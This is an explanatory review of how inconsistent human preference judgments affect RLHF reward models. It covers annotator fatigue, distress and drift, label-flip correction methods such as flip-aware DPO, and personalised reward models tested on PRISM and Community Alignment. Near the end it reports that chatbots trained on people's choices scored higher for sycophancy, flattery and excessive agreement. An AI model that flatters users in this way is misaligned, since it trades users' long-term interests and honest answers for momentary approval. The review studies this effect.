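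The order of the questions or responses can also affect an annotator's choice. A researcher can test for both effects by giving the same annotator the same pair in both formats and both orders. If the format is the cause, her answers should differ between formats but stay the same within each format, and most reversals should go in the same direction.

### Fatigue and distress

A tired annotator may make more mistakes, which only pull her choices towards an even split. But her preferences may also change. Ruth might normally choose the longer explanation 80 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent when she is too tired to read long answers.

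In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged stress can change annotators' preferences. They expect distressed annotators to favour responses that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings, agree without reservation and delay practical advice. They propose a way to test this but have no data on preference annotators. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who view violent or abusive material for long periods. Some preference annotators also read prompts about abuse or self-harm, but it isn't known how this affects their choices.

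The paper uses a simple model to show why the effect of stress might survive averaging. Suppose 20 per cent of the judgments come from annotators under stress, and stress raises their probability of choosing the more sympathetic response by 15 percentage points. The overall probability then rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, for example from 50 to 53 per cent. Under Bradley–Terry, that rise adds about 0.12 to the difference between the two responses' scores. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift.

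Training can increase the effect. In the ideal solution to the training objective given earlier, an extra score difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of producing the sympathetic response rather than the other by exp(0.12/τ), which is about 3.3 if τ is 0.1.

Shared working conditions would also make the data less informative than they look. If annotators are in equal groups of n, and judgments within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent annotators is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. These figures are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation for this kind of work.

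Only one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's five predictions is about the annotators themselves. They predict that annotators' preference for unconditional sympathy should grow with the total time they have spent on distressing material. Testing this would require records that companies don't publish. The other predictions are about the language models trained on the feedback. For example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect the sympathetic style to appear mainly on prompts about distress. This pattern would be weak evidence about annotators, because a company might have deliberately trained its chatbot to be sympathetic to distressed users.

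Annotation records could provide better evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for changes that occur within a session, after distressing topics, or in many annotators at once. A project could also randomize the prompt order and repeat some early comparisons at the end of the session and again the next morning. If fatigue caused Ruth's reversals, her choices should return to normal after a night's rest. A lasting change would suggest another cause.

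### Tastes change with experience

Ruth might love long explanations in her first month with a chatbot and find them tedious by the sixth. She may have learned the basics, or found that she can ask follow-up questions. Seeing better answers may also have raised her standards.

Preferences can change over much shorter periods. Simon et al. (2008), summarizing earlier research, note that people are often unsure what they prefer and change their preferences while making a decision. An annotator who has never thought about whether a chatbot should use headings may work out her view during the first twenty comparisons. The small follow-up of interface users described earlier is weak evidence of this.

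Repeating the same task later can distinguish drift from contextual preferences. If Ruth's taste depends on the task, she should choose the short answer for every unit conversion, whether in January or June. If her taste has drifted, she should choose differently in June even when the task is the same. With drift, test–retest agreement should also fall as the time between the two tests grows.

A change over time can still have other causes. The company may have replaced the language model, so that the long answers in June contain more padding than those in January. Or Ruth may have started asking about different topics. Having her repeat the same set of old comparisons every few months would rule out both explanations, because the prompts and responses wouldn't change.

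### Inattention

An inattentive annotator may skim a response, misread the prompt or click the wrong button. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, people sometimes chose the riskier bet but put a higher price on the safer one. This was the rarer type of reversal, and Lichtenstein and Slovic thought carelessness or a change of strategy during the experiment might explain it. In the first experiment, 144 of the 173 students never reversed their preference this way.

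These reversals rose from 6 per cent in the first experiment to 27 per cent in the second. One likely reason is that people in the second experiment named buying prices, which brought the two bets closer together in value, so a small fluctuation could change which one they valued more. Similarly, someone who never confuses a correct chatbot response with nonsense may still often change their choice between two good responses.

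An attention check usually includes an obviously bad response, so people who pass may still make careless mistakes when two responses are closer in quality. But as discussed earlier, inattention alone probably doesn't explain the contradictions that Ghafouri and colleagues found among people who passed.

Unlike the other causes, inattention should produce reversals unrelated to the task, the purpose or the question format, unless some prompts are more tiring to read than others. Inattention should be more common when an annotator answers faster than she could have read both responses. A project can estimate the effect of skimming by asking her to repeat these comparisons with a minimum reading time. If her fast choices often change and her slow ones rarely do, the fast ones are weak evidence of what she wants.

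## What happens when reversals are treated as label noise?

If a reward model has no input that could explain a reversal, training averages the opposite choices. When Ruth's appointment was unrecorded, her near-even split became a small score difference, as if she were nearly indifferent. If she picks the long ferritin answer 75 per cent of the time, the difference is 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues call a pattern like this a weak preference and consider training on it defensible. They make an exception for people who have no preference and for choices that follow the wording or order of the responses.

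The averaging is right when errors don't depend on the content. If Ruth always prefers the long answer but picks the short one by mistake 20 per cent of the time, the fitted reward difference is 1.39. If she makes that mistake 40 per cent of the time, the difference falls to 0.41, but the long answer still scores higher.

It loses information when the reversals have a cause, because indifference and two strong, opposite preferences can produce the same score difference.

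### One score for several circumstances

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when hidden context affects choices, Bradley–Terry training with a single score per response ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

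A response's Borda count depends on how often it wins, not on how much better it is when it wins. The numbers below come from an example in their proofs, with Ruth's circumstances added.

| Response about ferritin | Before an appointment (60%) | At work (30%) | On the bus (10%) | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Summary | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
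| One-line verdict | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The explanation has the highest average utility and beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. But the summary beats the verdict 90 per cent of the time, which gives it the highest Borda count. The best Bradley–Terry fit scores the summary 0.15 above the explanation and so predicts that Ruth will choose it over the explanation 54 per cent of the time, but she does so 40 per cent of the time.

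More comparisons would not solve the problem. Suppose the short answer is always worth 0 to Ruth, and the long one is worth 3 on half the days and −1 on the rest. She chooses each answer half the time. If the long answer were instead worth 1 on half the days and −3 on the rest, she would make the same choices, but its average value would be −1 instead of +1. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair of cases to prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Their proof assumes that Ruth always chooses the better response for her circumstances. If she sometimes chose the worse one by mistake, and her error rate depended on the difference in value between the responses, her choices could reveal something about the size of that difference, but only if the developer knew how it affected her error rate.

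They also prove that Bradley–Terry ranks responses by average utility if the hidden variation affects each response's utility independently and with the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild condition. Ordinary misjudgments could fit this description, but Ruth's circumstances don't, because they change the explanation's value by 10 points and leave the verdict's value unchanged.

Although people often cite the theorem in discussions of disagreement, it also applies to a single person. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context broadly enough to include the day of the week. The average is also easier to justify for one person than for a group, since nobody has to decide how Ruth's gains compare with Anders's losses. However, the theorem assumes that the mix of circumstances is the same for every pair of responses. If Ruth compared some pairs only on the bus and others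 only before appointments, the fitted ranking would also depend on that schedule.

Always giving Ruth the type of response she prefers on average is worth less to her than matching the response to her circumstances. Always giving her the summary is worth 2.8, and always giving her the explanation is worth 6. A chatbot that knew her circumstances could give her the explanation before an appointment, the summary at work and the verdict on the bus, which would be worth 7.1.

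### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of utilities for each response instead of one score. In one version, the distribution is normal, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The probability of choosing A over B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training uses the same comparisons as before. In a second version, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utilities.

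They tested both versions on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to elicit bad behaviour, so the reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To hide it, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Similarly, a reward model that reads the prompt can detect Ruth's reversal between cups and ferritin, but it has no information about her appointment.

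After the relabelling, in the version that uses normal distributions, the prompt and response accounted for a 0.89 share of the variation in utility for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined. A low share can therefore alert a developer to a missing input, but it can't show whether that input is a circumstance or a series of mistakes, because the definition of hidden context covers both. When Ruth chooses each response in a pair half the time, only comparisons with other responses provide information about the spread, because the formula gives 50 per cent whenever the means are equal, whatever the standard deviations.

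The researchers used the distributions to avoid responses with a bad worst case. They gave the reward models pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25 per cent of pairs. Ranking by the bottom percentile of the ten-value version reduced this to 13 per cent. This caution makes sense for harmful answers, but it would work badly for Ruth. Her worst cases are 0 for the explanation, 1 for the summary and 2 for the verdict, so a chatbot that chose by worst case would always give her the verdict, which has the lowest average.

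### Correcting for a fixed rate of flips

Other methods assume that some recorded choices are the reverse of the true preference, and try to undo these flips. The simplest uses one flip probability ε for every comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the corrected loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

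Here L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary loss for the recorded choice, and L(rejected, chosen) is the loss for the opposite choice. On average, the subtraction cancels the effect of the flips. At ε = 0.5 the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero. The guide gives 5 to 20 per cent as a realistic range for ε.

Correcting for label noise works for random slips but makes the error from a hidden reversal worse. Suppose 70 per cent of Ruth's prompts are factual and the rest are explanatory, and she wants short answers to the factual ones and long answers to the others. With a 20 per cent error rate, she picks the short response 62 per cent of the time overall. A reward model with a single weight for shortness learns a weight of 0.49. The corrected loss removes the slips and recovers a true rate of (0.62 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.70, so the weight rises to 0.85. The model now predicts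 more strongly that Ruth prefers short answers, even on explanatory prompts, where she wants long ones.

### A flip probability for each comparison

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that the chance of an error depends on what the annotator is reading. They describe annotation in two stages. The annotator first forms a preference that follows Bradley–Terry, with probability p for the response recorded as chosen. Something external, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering, then reverses the label with probability ε, which differs between comparisons. The probability of the recorded choice is

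$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

and the loss is −log p̃. For example, if p is 0.9 and ε is 0.3, the recorded choice has a probability of 0.66.

Nobody observes ε, so Xu and colleagues estimate it by logistic regression. The inputs are the length of each response, the probability the language model assigns to its text, and the reward implied by the model's current training. For each input, the regression uses the average over the two responses and the size of the difference between them, so swapping the responses doesn't change the estimate.

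Training starts with ordinary DPO on the recorded labels, then alternates between updating the flip model and the language model. The table below shows how the estimated flip probability changes the size of an update when p is 0.5.

| Flip probability ε | Size of the update | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Same as ordinary DPO |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | Same direction, but smaller |
| 0.5 | 0 | Ignores the comparison |
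| 0.8 | −0.30 | Trains towards the rejected response |

Xu and colleagues prove that if the flip probabilities are correct, the method recovers the preferences it would have learned from clean data. They also prove that if the preferences are correct, the flip model converges to the right parameters. Neither proof covers the realistic case in which both are unknown at the start.

In their main experiments, they injected flips by reversing the labels of pairs selected by a random logistic rule. The rule used features of the responses and was adjusted to select a given share of the pairs. They let the flip model use only length so that it wouldn't match the rule perfectly. The table gives the accuracy of a small language model, Pythia-1B, on test labels with no injected flips.

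| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, flip-aware | HH_Golden, DPO | HH_Golden, flip-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

With 40 per cent of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, the best competing method reached only 54.1 per cent. The results were similar for two larger models. These results are strong evidence that the method can undo flips that follow a simple rule.

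Only the first row uses unaltered labels, and the meaning of its gain is less clear. Accuracy on UltraFeedback was about five points higher than with DPO, but the resulting answers did no better when another language model judged them. The judge chose them over the starting model's answers 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 67.0 per cent for ordinary DPO. None of the experiments included repeated judgments by the same person, so they don't show that the labels the method corrected in the unaltered data were errors.

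### When the supposed error is the preference

Xu and colleagues reversed the labels in one region of the data and left the rest unchanged. An annotator whose preferences really do change with response length would produce the same labels, so the injected flips look exactly like a contextual preference.

Ruth's choices show how this can go wrong. Her explanatory prompts get longer responses on average than her factual prompts, so a flip model that uses average length can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Two explanations then fit her choices equally well. For simplicity, both treat her true preference as certain.

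| Explanation | Factual prompts | Explanatory prompts | Predicted choices of the short response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her taste depends on the prompt | Wants short, 20% flipped | Wants long, 20% flipped | 80% and 20% |
| She always wants short answers | Wants short, 20% flipped | Wants short, 80% flipped | 80% and 20% |

The loss is 0.50 nats per choice under both explanations, and collecting more single judgments can't distinguish them. But under the second explanation, the flip-aware loss reverses Ruth's choices on explanatory prompts, so the chatbot learns to give her two sentences about ferritin even though she kept choosing five paragraphs.

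Which explanation training finds depends on the rest of the model. If the score has a single weight for shortness, it can't change direction between prompts, but the flip probability can change. Adding the flip model then lowers the loss from 0.66 to 0.50, which looks like an improvement. A score that uses the prompt could learn Ruth's real taste during the initial DPO training, leaving little for the flip model to explain. This is quite possible in Xu and colleagues' method, because the language model takes the prompt as input. The danger of mistaking a real preference for noise is greater when that preference is rare in the data, because the score is likely to learn the common pattern first.

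A developer could check by testing the score, without the flip model, on Ruth's recorded choices. The first explanation predicts 80 per cent of them and the second 62 per cent. But someone already convinced that the explanatory labels are wrong could dismiss the result, because the test labels would have the same supposed errors.

### Using repeats to set the flip probability

Repeated comparisons would provide better evidence. Suppose Ruth agrees with herself on 82 per cent of pairs of short responses but only 52 per cent of pairs of long ones. Under the earlier assumptions about errors, her error rates are 10 per cent for short pairs and 40 per cent for long ones. Xu and colleagues designed their method for this situation, and a developer could set ε to these rates instead of estimating it from single judgments. A choice between short responses would then count about five times as much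 as one between long responses (ln 9 against ln 1.5).

If her taste depends on the prompt, she should instead agree with herself on 68 per cent of both kinds of prompt. As before, that figure fits an error rate of either 20 or 80 per cent, but careless reading can't plausibly make someone choose the response she dislikes four times out of five. A developer should therefore keep ε below 0.5 unless there is separate evidence of a systematic fault, such as software that swapped the labels.

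*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows that a single judgment gives little evidence of whether its label was flipped. Suppose half the labels are flipped and the true scores are known. The best possible guess about whether a label is flipped is still wrong 27 per cent of the time when the two responses' scores differ by 1, and 5 per cent of the time when they differ by 3. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires score differences of around ln n, which is 6.9 for a thousand comparisons. When the difference is that large, people pick the better response 99.9 per cent of the time, so the scores of two good answers won't differ by enough.

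### Filtering and down-weighting

The bluntest alternative is to remove inconsistent annotators. A filter based on exact repeats is safer than the one Ghafouri and colleagues tested, which could remove people for drawing distinctions between prompts. Suppose a project kept everyone who gave the same answer on at least 12 of 20 repeats. Someone with Ruth's 20 per cent error rate would have an 84 per cent chance of being kept, and someone who clicks at random would have a 25 per cent chance. If the project removed Ruth, it would lose her clear preferences along with her mistakes.

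Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting answers from people with no preference, and improving the questions when people construct a preference on the spot. They would keep real preferences in the training data, even when people disagree. This would keep Ruth's reversal in the data if the developer could classify it correctly, which again requires more than one judgment per comparison.

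Down-weighting keeps a doubtful choice but reduces its influence. Unlike correction, it never trains the chatbot towards the response that Ruth rejected. The three-day retest gave estimated error rates of 29 per cent for slight preferences and 15 per cent for strong ones. At those rates, a slight preference should count about half as much as a strong one (0.90 against 1.73 in log odds). That retest was small, so a project would need to run its own retest to set the weights.

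Down-weighting can still hide a reversal if Ruth's slight preferences are concentrated in one kind of prompt. Suppose she strongly prefers short answers to factual questions and slightly prefers long answers when she asks for an explanation. Down-weighting would then push a reward model with one weight for length even further towards short answers. A model with a separate weight for each kind of prompt would keep the direction of both preferences.

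Some evidence suggests that correcting labels works better than down-weighting them. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each label as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied, based on how strongly the language model in training agrees with it. On four benchmarks, a reward model rated this method's answers above those of ordinary DPO 59.0 per cent of the time. The rate was 53.4 per cent for down-weighting alone, and 51.6 per cent for the full method without the option to reverse a label. But Cho and colleagues chose the four benchmarks where these differences were clearest. On two others, the full method did worse than ordinary DPO, with rates of 42.5 and 45.8 per cent.

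The method in the same study may overcorrect. When Cho and colleagues deliberately swapped 5 per cent of the labels, it assigned 26.5 per cent of its weight to the flipped category. They note that some of the excess may reflect natural errors in the data. They also acknowledge that the method can reinforce its own early mistakes, because it uses the language model's current preferences to identify flipped labels. If that model had learned that people like short answers, the method would tend to classify Ruth's choices of long explanations as flips.

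Down-weighting may also be safer when the assumed pattern of errors is wrong. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared a method that reduces the weight of suspect pairs with one that models noise explicitly. When injected flips depended on length and affected at least 20 per cent of the labels, the noise-modelling method did worse than ordinary DPO, while the down-weighting method's performance declined gradually.

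A project can also ask annotators how strong their preferences are. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger to set how far apart the scores should be. In simulations, the method tolerated errors in these judgments, including errors that were more likely when the preferences were similar in strength. Such judgments could show whether Ruth is indifferent or has strong but opposite preferences in different circumstances, as long as the developer didn't average them across those circumstances.

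## Do reward models with one fixed profile per person predict choices?

Reward models with fixed profiles predict real people's choices better than chance, but so do shared reward models. There is little evidence that the personal part of the profile helps. In the most direct test, removing it barely changed accuracy. The best evidence that it helps is an experiment in which 530 people compared a personalised chatbot with a shared one and slightly preferred the personalised one.

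### How LoRe fits a profile

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons from many users to fit the shared directions and each user's weights at the same time. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so each profile is a mixture of the shared directions. For a new user, training keeps the directions fixed and fits only her weights.

Suppose there are two directions. One always scores the short response 3 higher than the long one, and the other always scores the long response 3 higher. If Ruth's weight on the first direction is w, the short response leads by

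$$3w - 3(1-w) = 6w - 3$$

If she picks the short response in three of her first four comparisons, the best-fitting w satisfies 6w − 3 = ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, so w = 0.68. The reward model then predicts that she will pick the short response 75 per cent of the time, whatever the prompt.

Four comparisons are too few to rely on. If Ruth's true rate of picking the short response is 75 per cent, she has a 42 per cent chance of picking it exactly three times. She has a 32 per cent chance of picking it all four times, which gives a prediction of 95 per cent, and a 21 per cent chance of picking it twice, which gives 50 per cent. The prediction is also 50 per cent if she wants short answers to two factual prompts and long answers to two explanatory ones, unless training has produced a direction that combines the prompt with length.

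### User codes and written descriptions

Poddar and colleagues proposed an earlier method, variational preference learning, in 2024. A neural network converts a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over codes, which are short lists of numbers. The reward model takes a code as input along with the prompt and response. During training, codes are sampled from the distribution so that the reward model also learns to handle codes that belong to no training user.

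This reward model is more flexible than a weighted sum, because a person's code can change how the model scores length on different kinds of prompt. But each person still has only one code, inferred from her comparisons even if she has made only a few. When Bose and colleagues tested the method, adding more comparisons from a new user hardly changed her code or improved the predictions.

A profile can also be a written summary of a person's past choices, which a language model writes and the developer adds to every prompt. The summary can include conditions, such as "short answers to factual questions, full explanations about health", which LoRe's weights can express only if the model has suitable directions. Including conditions helps only if the language model noticed them in the person's past choices.

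### PRISM and Community Alignment

The two main datasets for testing these methods are PRISM and Community Alignment. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how PRISM's participants talked to 21 language models in 2023. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about the person's values or a controversial subject. Participants typed an opening message and rated up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued with the model they had rated highest, rating two of its responses at each turn. This produced 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations. Researchers convert the ratings into pairwise comparisons.

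PRISM is poorly suited to finding reversals in length preferences because its models were instructed to keep responses under 50 words. In PRISM, Ruth could not have chosen between two sentences and five paragraphs about ferritin. The dataset also has little data per person, an average of between five and six conversations.

Community Alignment is larger, with about 233,000 comparisons in several languages from representative samples in five countries. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 of its English-language participants, who had a median of 225 usable pairs each.

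### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues tested the personal part of the reward model by setting every user's deviation from the population average to zero and predicting the held-out choices again. On Community Alignment, this changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, pooled over different numbers of directions and random starting points. That is roughly six choices out of about 9,000 held-out pairs.

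The population part was useful. The full model predicted about 67 per cent of choices correctly, 3 percentage points more than the ordinary reward model whose features it used. But on both datasets, a person's own fitted direction predicted her choices no better than that of another user chosen at random.

The profiles were no better for new users. The researchers fitted the shared directions to 140 people, then fitted a personal deviation for each of 60 others, using 5 to 50 comparisons per person.

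| Comparisons from the new user | Population part only | With a personal part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

The losses are small and could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

Training penalised large deviations, and a strong penalty could have produced the null result by shrinking them to almost nothing. Tuning had selected the strongest penalty in the original search, so the researchers repeated the test with nine penalty strengths, including zero. With no penalty, the change was −0.0012 ± 0.0024. They also found no gain among the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

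With so small an average gain, at most a few users could have had strong personal tastes, unless the profiles made predictions worse for others. If accuracy had risen by 10 percentage points for 10 of the 200 users, the average would have risen by half a point, more than twice the reported margin.

### The fault in LoRe's data

These results conflict with those of Bose and colleagues, who reported 71.0 per cent accuracy on PRISM for LoRe and 62.5 per cent for a shared reward model. LoRe reached 71.0 per cent even for new users, with an average of fewer than four training examples per user.

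Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe mistakenly stored chosen responses as ordinary text but rejected responses as lists, so the rejected ones reached the reward model with added brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could therefore predict almost every choice from the punctuation, in both the training and test data. Correcting the formatting lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the ordinary reward model.

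Private correspondence with Bose's team indicated that the fault had affected the published accuracies too. It isn't clear how, since the published figure was 71 per cent rather than 98, and the brackets should have helped the shared model just as much. But a separate rerun in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* also found no advantage for LoRe on PRISM, with LoRe scoring 60.0 per cent and the shared model 60.1.

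In that rerun, LoRe did slightly better than the shared model on a dataset of Reddit summaries, where each training annotator supplied 100 or 150 comparisons. LoRe scored 61.3 per cent against the shared model's 59.5 with 100 comparisons, and 61.7 against 60.9 with 150. Personal weights may therefore help a little when each person gives many judgments of the same kind.

### Why might the personal part add nothing?

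People in these datasets may mostly want the same things. To test how stable these shared preferences are, Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. One half's direction predicted the other half's choices with 66.97 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the 67.17 per cent for that half's own direction. This is good evidence of a shared preference, but the shared direction still fails to predict a third of the choices. If the error rate were 20 per cent, as in the small three-day retest, a perfect model would reach 80 per cent, leaving about 13 percentage points that individual tastes, context or better shared features might explain.

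Similar users also make it harder to learn the shared directions. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves that fixed-profile models learn efficiently only if users' weights vary enough to cover every direction that could change which response is best. Suppose everyone in the training data gives code shortness and health shortness the same weight. Their choices then reveal only a general taste for short answers and give training no signal for separating the two features. No profile built on the resulting directions could represent Ruth, who wants short answers about code and long ones about health. Kang assumes that each person's true weights are fixed, so the proof doesn't cover tastes that depend on circumstances missing from the features.

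There may also have been too little data. PRISM gives each user about 15 comparisons. If Ruth favours one end of an attribute 60 per cent of the time, she will choose it in about 9 of them, which is hard to distinguish from the 7 or 8 expected by chance. In Community Alignment, the median user had about 135 comparisons left for training. With that many, Ruth would choose her preferred end about 81 times, against 67 or 68 by chance. This difference is 2.3 standard deviations, so many moderate tastes should have been detectable if the responses regularly differed on the attribute.

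To test this explanation, the researchers planted a preference in PRISM's data. They divided users into two groups with opposite tastes along one direction and altered the response embeddings to match. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted signal to 0.83 with it, so the method can recover a strong personal taste from very little data.

However, the planted taste was extremely strong. Each difference between two responses is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and its typical size along a random direction is 1/64 of its length. The weakest planted taste in the published results was half the median length, or 32 times that typical size. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would detect a moderate taste.

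Unsuitable features could also explain the result. The embeddings came from a reward model trained to predict which response people generally prefer, and that training may have discarded differences that matter only to some people. Barreto and colleagues had a similar problem when they refitted the last layer of an ordinary reward model for each simulated rater.

Neither of the main controls tests this explanation. In the PRISM control, the researchers added the preference directly to the embeddings. In the other, they simulated 60 users with known tastes judging the same pool of 1,200 responses. A user's own direction predicted these choices 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a single direction fitted to everyone. But the researchers calculated the choices from the same embeddings they gave the reward model, so the embeddings were certain to contain the relevant information,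 whereas real tastes might depend on something they leave out.

Finally, each person's tastes might change with context and cancel out. If Ruth wants short facts and long explanations equally often, her weight on length will be close to zero, and her personal part will look useless.

None of the controls tested this explanation, because each planted user's taste stayed the same across prompts. A suitable control would have half of the users favour a direction on factual prompts and oppose it on explanatory ones, and the other half do the reverse. If removing the personal part still made no difference, a null result on real data could hide the same kind of reversal.

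This null result could also occur if nearly everyone shares the same contextual preferences, because the population part of the model could learn them and leave nothing for the personal part to explain. The near-zero effect of length in the same dataset is also consistent with this explanation.

### Gains reported for other models

Kang calls the evidence for personalisation mixed, citing work from 2025 in which shared models often matched or beat personalised ones. The gains reported in 2026 are mostly small, or come from tests that don't isolate the effect of the profile.

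In the rerun where LoRe showed no advantage on PRISM, a new method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), scored 61.8 per cent, 1.7 percentage points above the shared model. VRF represents each user's tastes as a probability distribution and gives less weight to comparisons where the shared directions disagree. The gain seems larger than random variation between runs, but it may not come from learning individual tastes. When the researchers replaced VRF's training loss with the ordinary one, accuracy fell to 58.2 per cent, below the shared model. VRF's lead over the next-best personalised method was also largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one comparison from each new user. One comparison reveals very little about a person, so some of the lead probably came from better shared directions.

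*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. The researchers had a language model write two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that met the user's known requirements and one written to ignore them. Across all the questions, a reward model with variational user codes picked the answer that met the requirements 65 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a shared reward model trained on the same task. Another personalised method did no better than chance. The strongest general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored about 75 per cent without any information about the user.

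The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test whether a profile predicts a person's later choices. Its correct answers also come from written requirements, and the users never chose between the two responses.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method with real people, who preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67 per cent of the time. But the default answers are a weak baseline, because a model tuned to what most of these people liked might have beaten them just as often. Zhang and colleagues also report strong results for P-GenRM on PRISM and Chatbot Arena, but it writes new scoring criteria for each query, so it isn't a fixed-profile model.

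### The PRISM-X experiment

For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back about two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked to four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM choices, and the third also had a profile learned from the person's own choices. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the person.

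The personal profile was a fixed list of numbers that the chatbot received before every prompt. Kirk and colleagues trained the chatbots directly on the choices, without a separate reward model, so the experiment tests how a fixed profile affects the answers, not how well a reward model predicts choices.

Participants completed four rounds, one each on a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they picked the best response to their opening message, continued all four conversations, and then ranked and rated them. They also said how much they would pay for each chatbot.

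| Measure | Personal profile | Trained on everyone | Ordinary model | Written description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked as best first response | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first, relative to the ordinary model | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rating out of 100, relative to the ordinary model | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly price, relative to the ordinary model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

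Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's choices. When people picked one of the two trained chatbots as best after the first response, they picked the one with their profile about 53 per cent of the time. The difference between these two chatbots was statistically significant for ratings (p = 0.035 after correction for multiple tests), borderline for first responses (0.054) and prices (0.052), and not significant for rankings (0.31).

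Even this small difference may not be due to the profile, because the two chatbots also had different training objectives. A stricter test would give people the personalised chatbot with someone else's profile, as Eldagla and colleagues did with their fitted directions. If people liked it as much as the version with their own profile, the personal information could not explain its advantage.

Response length may also explain part of the results. The trained chatbots wrote longer first responses, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 57 per cent higher odds of a person picking a response. The personalised chatbot still beat the ordinary one after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, and its advantage shrank much less than that of the chatbot trained on everyone. This is some evidence that the profile did more than make responses longer.

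The chatbots with written descriptions gave the shortest responses, and adjusting for length removed their disadvantage in the rankings. They were also small models with simple instructions, so a stronger model might make better use of a description.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a profile is small because different people ask about different things. Training on everyone's choices can teach a chatbot which responses people prefer for each kind of prompt, so the shared chatbot may already suit each person.

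The experiment doesn't show whether any individual's preferences changed between subjects. The average advantage of the trained chatbots was similar for all four subjects, but opposite changes in different people could cancel out. Each person also ranked the chatbots only once per subject, and the chatbots differed in many attributes.

A related test measured how well a written profile predicts individual choices. GPT-4o received each person's demographic details and statements about their values and preferences, then read the four conversations and predicted the ranking. It identified the person's favourite 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess. People's own ratings agreed with their top-ranked conversation far more often, 68.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also favoured whichever conversation it read first. Kirk and colleagues don't report how well it did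 without the profile, so some of its success may come from recognising generally better conversations.

### Choices made after a few minutes

People gave their final ratings after talking to the four chatbots for as little as two minutes, or about five turns. Kirk and colleagues warn that what people like after a few minutes may be bad for them over months or years. They had a language model score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The trained chatbots scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy, which includes flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 higher for acting like a friend. They also gave more specific answers.

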